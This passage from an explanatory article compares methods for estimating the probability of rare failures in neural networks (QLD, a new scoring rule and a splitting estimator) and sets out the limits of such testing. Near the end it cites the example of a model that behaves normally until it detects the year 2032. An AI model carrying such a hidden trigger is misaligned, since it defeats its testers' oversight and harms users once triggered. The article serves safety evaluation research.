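One group of estimators searches for inputs that produce the target token and then reweights them, as in importance sampling. Another estimator, called QLD, uses only ordinary inputs. It records the network's internal state just before the output for each input, splits each state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 recorded states into 100 million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target. However, QLD treats the two parts as independent. If a strong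 push towards the token usually comes with something that cancels it, the recombined states will contain failures that never happen.

Comparing estimators requires a score, and the usual ones break down here. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, which is undefined when q is zero, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The squared difference between the logarithms of p and q has the same problem. A search that finds no input producing the target returns an estimate of exactly zero, and one such estimate among hundreds makes the average score meaningless. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates with ax^c + b before scoring them, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. Adding b raises the zero estimates above zero. Parulekar and Liu point out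 that choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real system.

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that needs no such step. It replaces the Itakura–Saito weight of 1/t², which becomes infinite at zero, with 1/(t + ε)^α, where ε is a tiny constant, so the penalty for an estimate of zero is large but finite. With α = 2 and the value of ε from their experiments, the penalty for a one-in-a-billion event is about 3,000 if the estimate is zero and about 750 if it is a thousand times too low. The penalty for zero depends on the ε that the tester picks, but the ranking of the estimators hardly changed when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

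They also proposed an estimator that breaks one very rare event into many fairly common ones. It ranks a population of internal states by how close each comes to producing the target token. It then discards the lower-ranked states, copies the others, shifts the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If half of the states survive each round, reaching the target after 30 rounds corresponds to a probability of (1/2)^30, about one in a billion.

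On 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, the input searches often returned zero for the rarest. QLD never did, but it overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The new estimator was closer to the truth on average but made larger errors in both directions on individual tokens. It matched or beat QLD under scores that penalize underestimates and overestimates about equally. QLD did better under scores that penalize underestimates more, because its errors were mostly overestimates. Someone auditing a system for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer QLD, but someone who must investigate every alarm might not.

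These experiments were much simpler than a test of a commercial chatbot would be. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were strings of random tokens, and the failure was a single token. Even the true probabilities are known only roughly at the low end of the range, where 4.3 billion inputs produce about four examples. QLD and the new estimator also construct states that may not correspond to any possible text, in which case their estimates include failures that no user could cause.

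### Situations that no test contains

Each of these methods tests for a stated behaviour over a stated set of inputs. Jones and colleagues need a list of behaviours and a supply of typical queries, Angell and colleagues need a judge, Dorman and colleagues need a quantity to push up or down, and low-probability estimation needs a formula for the inputs. More computing power cannot make up for anything the tester leaves out at this stage. The harbour company can test its program on a million mornings from a log without gales and estimate the failure rate to six decimal places, but that estimate will not cover mornings with gales.

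Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the inputs the tester specifies contain no sign of that date, the true probability of failure over them is zero, and a perfect estimator will return zero. If they include such signs, however rarely, the probability is above zero and an estimator could detect it. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for finding such failures than methods that only observe its outputs, because the network contains the mechanism for the failure long before anything triggers it. The evidence so far comes from networks of one to four layers.

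Testers can also search for failures directly, by trying many prompts or by training the model to misbehave. The mix of inputs need not be realistic, so a search can reach situations that random queries never would. But it doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. Jones and colleagues note that a search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because testers looked in the wrong place. When a search finds nothing, testers can't use the rule of three to bound the failure rate, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures the search would have found.

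Forecasts can at least help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a fixed budget would find worse failures with many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real users' queries after release. This monitoring would pick up new sorts of query, but it can warn of a failure only if some queries come close to causing it first.
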